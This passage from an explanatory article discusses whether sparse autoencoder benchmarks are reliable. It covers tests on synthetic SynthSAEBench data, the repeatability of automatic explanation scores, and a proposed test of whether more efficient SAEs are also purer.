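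Researchers can use the same kind of data to test the scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their directions matched the known features. Sparse probing did reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 in most of the relevant tests. But when detecting a single feature from 16 latents, nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate, even though the average cosine between its directions and the matching features was only 0.56 to 0.79. On another score, which measures how well removing latents corrects a biased classifier, a perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

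Automatic explanation can't be tested this way, because artificial vectors come with no text to describe. Its scores are at least repeatable, though that doesn't establish that they measure purity. In five runs on one Gemma SAE, Chanin obtained an average score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and estimated that a difference of more than about 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be noise.

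Researchers could also use artificial data, where true polysemanticity is known, to test the assumption behind the audit by Mencattini and colleagues. Existing results partly support them. In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction, while another kind of SAE reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. However, these results compare different designs with the same number of latents, whereas the audit compared SAEs within one design. A closer test would vary the dictionary size within a design and count how often the more efficient SAE is also the purer one.
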